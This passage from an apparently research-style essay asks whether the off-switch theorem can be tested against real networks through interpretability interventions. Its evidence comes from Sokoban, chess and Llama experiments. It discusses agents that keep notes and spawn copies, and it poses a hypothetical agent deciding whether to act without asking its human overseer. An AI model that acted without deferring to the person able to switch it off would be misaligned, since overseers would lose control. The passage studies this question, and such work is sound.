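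An agent that maximises expected reward would take the shorter path regardless of which path connected first. The network therefore has a plan, a mechanism for choosing and something like a value, but the value doesn't play the role that an expected-utility theorem requires. Premise 2, that the agent model belongs to the theorem's class, is meant to rule out this kind of mismatch.

Bush and colleagues (2025) concurrently studied the same kind of network using probes and interventions. According to the Taufeeque team, these interventions covered 200 hand-made levels. Jenner and colleagues (2024) used interventions and a probe to find evidence that the chess network Leela Chess Zero looks ahead to later moves.

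### Beliefs, values and choices in one test

The off-switch theorem needs a belief, a value and a choice that work together. The nearest results cover these separately:

| Evidence | Interventions or probes | Belief | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facts in Llama | Interchange interventions | A city's country, continent and language | Not tested | Not tested |
| Multiple choice in Llama | Interchange interventions | Not tested | Not tested | Position of the chosen answer |
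| Sokoban, 2024 | Probes, then interventions | Not tested | Not found | Planned pushes |
| Sokoban, 2025 | Interventions and analysis of weights | Not tested | Strength of a path, by analogy | Planned pushes and next move |
| Chess | Interventions and a probe | Not tested | Not tested | Later moves |

A model's representation of a city's country is like a belief because it can be wrong, but it isn't a degree of belief such as p. Sokoban and chess can't provide a degree of belief either, because the whole board is visible and the effects of the player's moves are certain. The Sokoban experiments set activations to chosen values instead of copying them from another level, so they don't use interchange interventions and have no IIA.

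There is less evidence for goals in language models. The 2026 studies of goal-directedness and deception described earlier did not show that a language model uses a goal of its own, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

A joint test would give a language model a decision under uncertainty and replace its representations of the probability, the payoffs and the penalty for asking, each with one from a different source input. None of these studies includes such a test. The result would apply to one decision in one forward pass, while the systems that worry people most make thousands of decisions.

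### What one forward pass leaves out

A forward pass of a language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A separate program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In 2026, AI agents can repeat this for hours. They write out their reasoning, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, save notes and start copies of themselves to work on parts of a task. All the links between these steps lie outside any single forward pass.

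Suppose an agent in the off-switch game writes in its notes that the act has a 60% chance of being good, then checks the cost of asking and decides later. An experimenter finds this belief in the activations and raises it to 95% for one forward pass. The next token may change. But on the following pass, the model reads the note again and can recompute the 60% belief, so the agent may still defer. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the belief.

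Similarly, when Taufeeque and colleagues forced a bad plan on the Sokoban network and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. They suspect this happened partly because they had changed the state only at the current square, leaving contradictory information at other squares.

Actions in the world can also be part of how a system decides. The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward by 0.1. The probes showed that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the team gave the network six idle steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The circling would look like a mistake in a causal model of a single move, but a model of the whole game would show that it gives the network more forward passes before a move it can't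 undo.

### A causal model of the whole system

To apply a theorem to an agent's behaviour over a whole task, the low-level causal model would need variables for everything that carries information from one step to another:

- **The text.** Each token is a variable, and its function includes the random choice among likely tokens. The abstraction equation then has to compare probability distributions, or the experimenter has to fix the random numbers in advance.
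- **Notes and files.** These persist between steps. A program usually decides which of them the model sees and when to shorten old text, so that program belongs in the causal model too.
- **Tools.** A search engine or a command line responds to the agent's requests. An experimenter can record or simulate these responses, but can't rerun the live internet with one detail changed.
- **Copies.** Each copy has the same weights but its own text and activations, and the copies affect one another through messages.
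- **People.** The human who allows an act or presses the off switch is part of the system if the theorem's conclusion is about her.

In such a model, the high-level belief p might correspond to some activations, a sentence in the notes and a message to another copy, so a swap would have to change all of them consistently. Suppose three copies vote on whether to act without asking, and the experimenter changes one copy's belief. If the other two still vote to ask, the system asks. The swap would fail even if the three copies, treated as one agent as Jørgensen and colleagues describe, had a belief that determines what they do.

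Matching two runs is also harder for agents. The alignments in *MIB* already have to adjust to the text of each question, because the letter of the right answer appears at a different position in each. Two runs of an agent can diverge so far that at step 400 one is reading a file while the other is writing an email. To copy "the belief at the moment of decision" from one run to the other, a researcher first has to specify what counts as that moment in each.

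The compute needed to test a claim grows with the length of the run. Testing the claim about network A took 300 swaps and 600 forward passes. If each run takes 100,000 passes and the swap comes early, 300 swaps take up to 60 million passes.

An agent's written notes are easier to intervene on than the internal states of a single network. The notes are readable, so an experimenter can replace a sentence from one run with the corresponding sentence from another without searching for a rotation. This tests whether the agent's later choices depend on the note. They may not, because a system can write down a belief without using it, just as network D stored p without using it to decide whether to act.

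A narrower claim avoids most of these problems. We can treat all the earlier text as the input and study only the passes in which the agent decides whether to ask or act. The off-switch theorem is about a single decision, so it could apply there if the swaps succeed. It would then cover only that decision given that text, not how the agent came to write the text or what it will do 1,000 steps later.

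### Searching for the high-level model

So far, researchers have mostly automated the mapping. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls the usual strategy "what-then-where", in which researchers first guess an algorithm and then search for it in the activations. DAS automates the search and a trained mask automates the choice of subspace size, but people still guess the algorithm. The Alpaca team acknowledge that they can only test the causal models they think of. In the study of months, DAS located the result but didn't show that it might be an ordinary sum. In the Sokoban study, the researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand before using a simple automatic method to label the channels of four more networks, trained from different random starting points.

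Trying every possible high-level model works only for tiny tasks. If a task has four yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible yes-or-no variables, or 32,768 if we count a variable and its opposite as one. If each test took 502 seconds, as DAS did on the original pair task, testing all 32,768 would take about half a year. With ten inputs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible variables.

Another approach is to find meaningful features without a hypothesis and build the high-level model from them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such features, but Mueller and colleagues found that these features worked no better than plain neurons. For the position of the right answer in Llama, the best scores were 65% with sparse autoencoder features, 73% with neurons, and 91% with DAS, which was guided by the high-level model.

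Automatic methods are better at finding circuits, the parts of a network that matter for a task. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace the activations outside it with those from another input and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer moves from normal. They average this over circuits of many sizes, and a score of zero is perfect. On arithmetic in Llama, the best methods' scores rounded to 0.00, while random circuits scored 0.75. Yet the carry variable never scored above 65% on the benchmark's test of addition in the same model. Even when we know almost exactly which parts of a network do the arithmetic, we may therefore be wrong about the algorithm they use.

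For an applicability claim, the theorem already supplies most of the high-level model, so guessing that model is less of a bottleneck. Someone still has to specify what the theorem leaves open, such as the utility function and the evidence the belief depends on. If the agent model fails the test, automation could help find another model that describes the network.

A language model could propose candidates for either purpose, but the test would have to become stricter as the number of candidates grew, as it does when a supplier makes repeated attempts.
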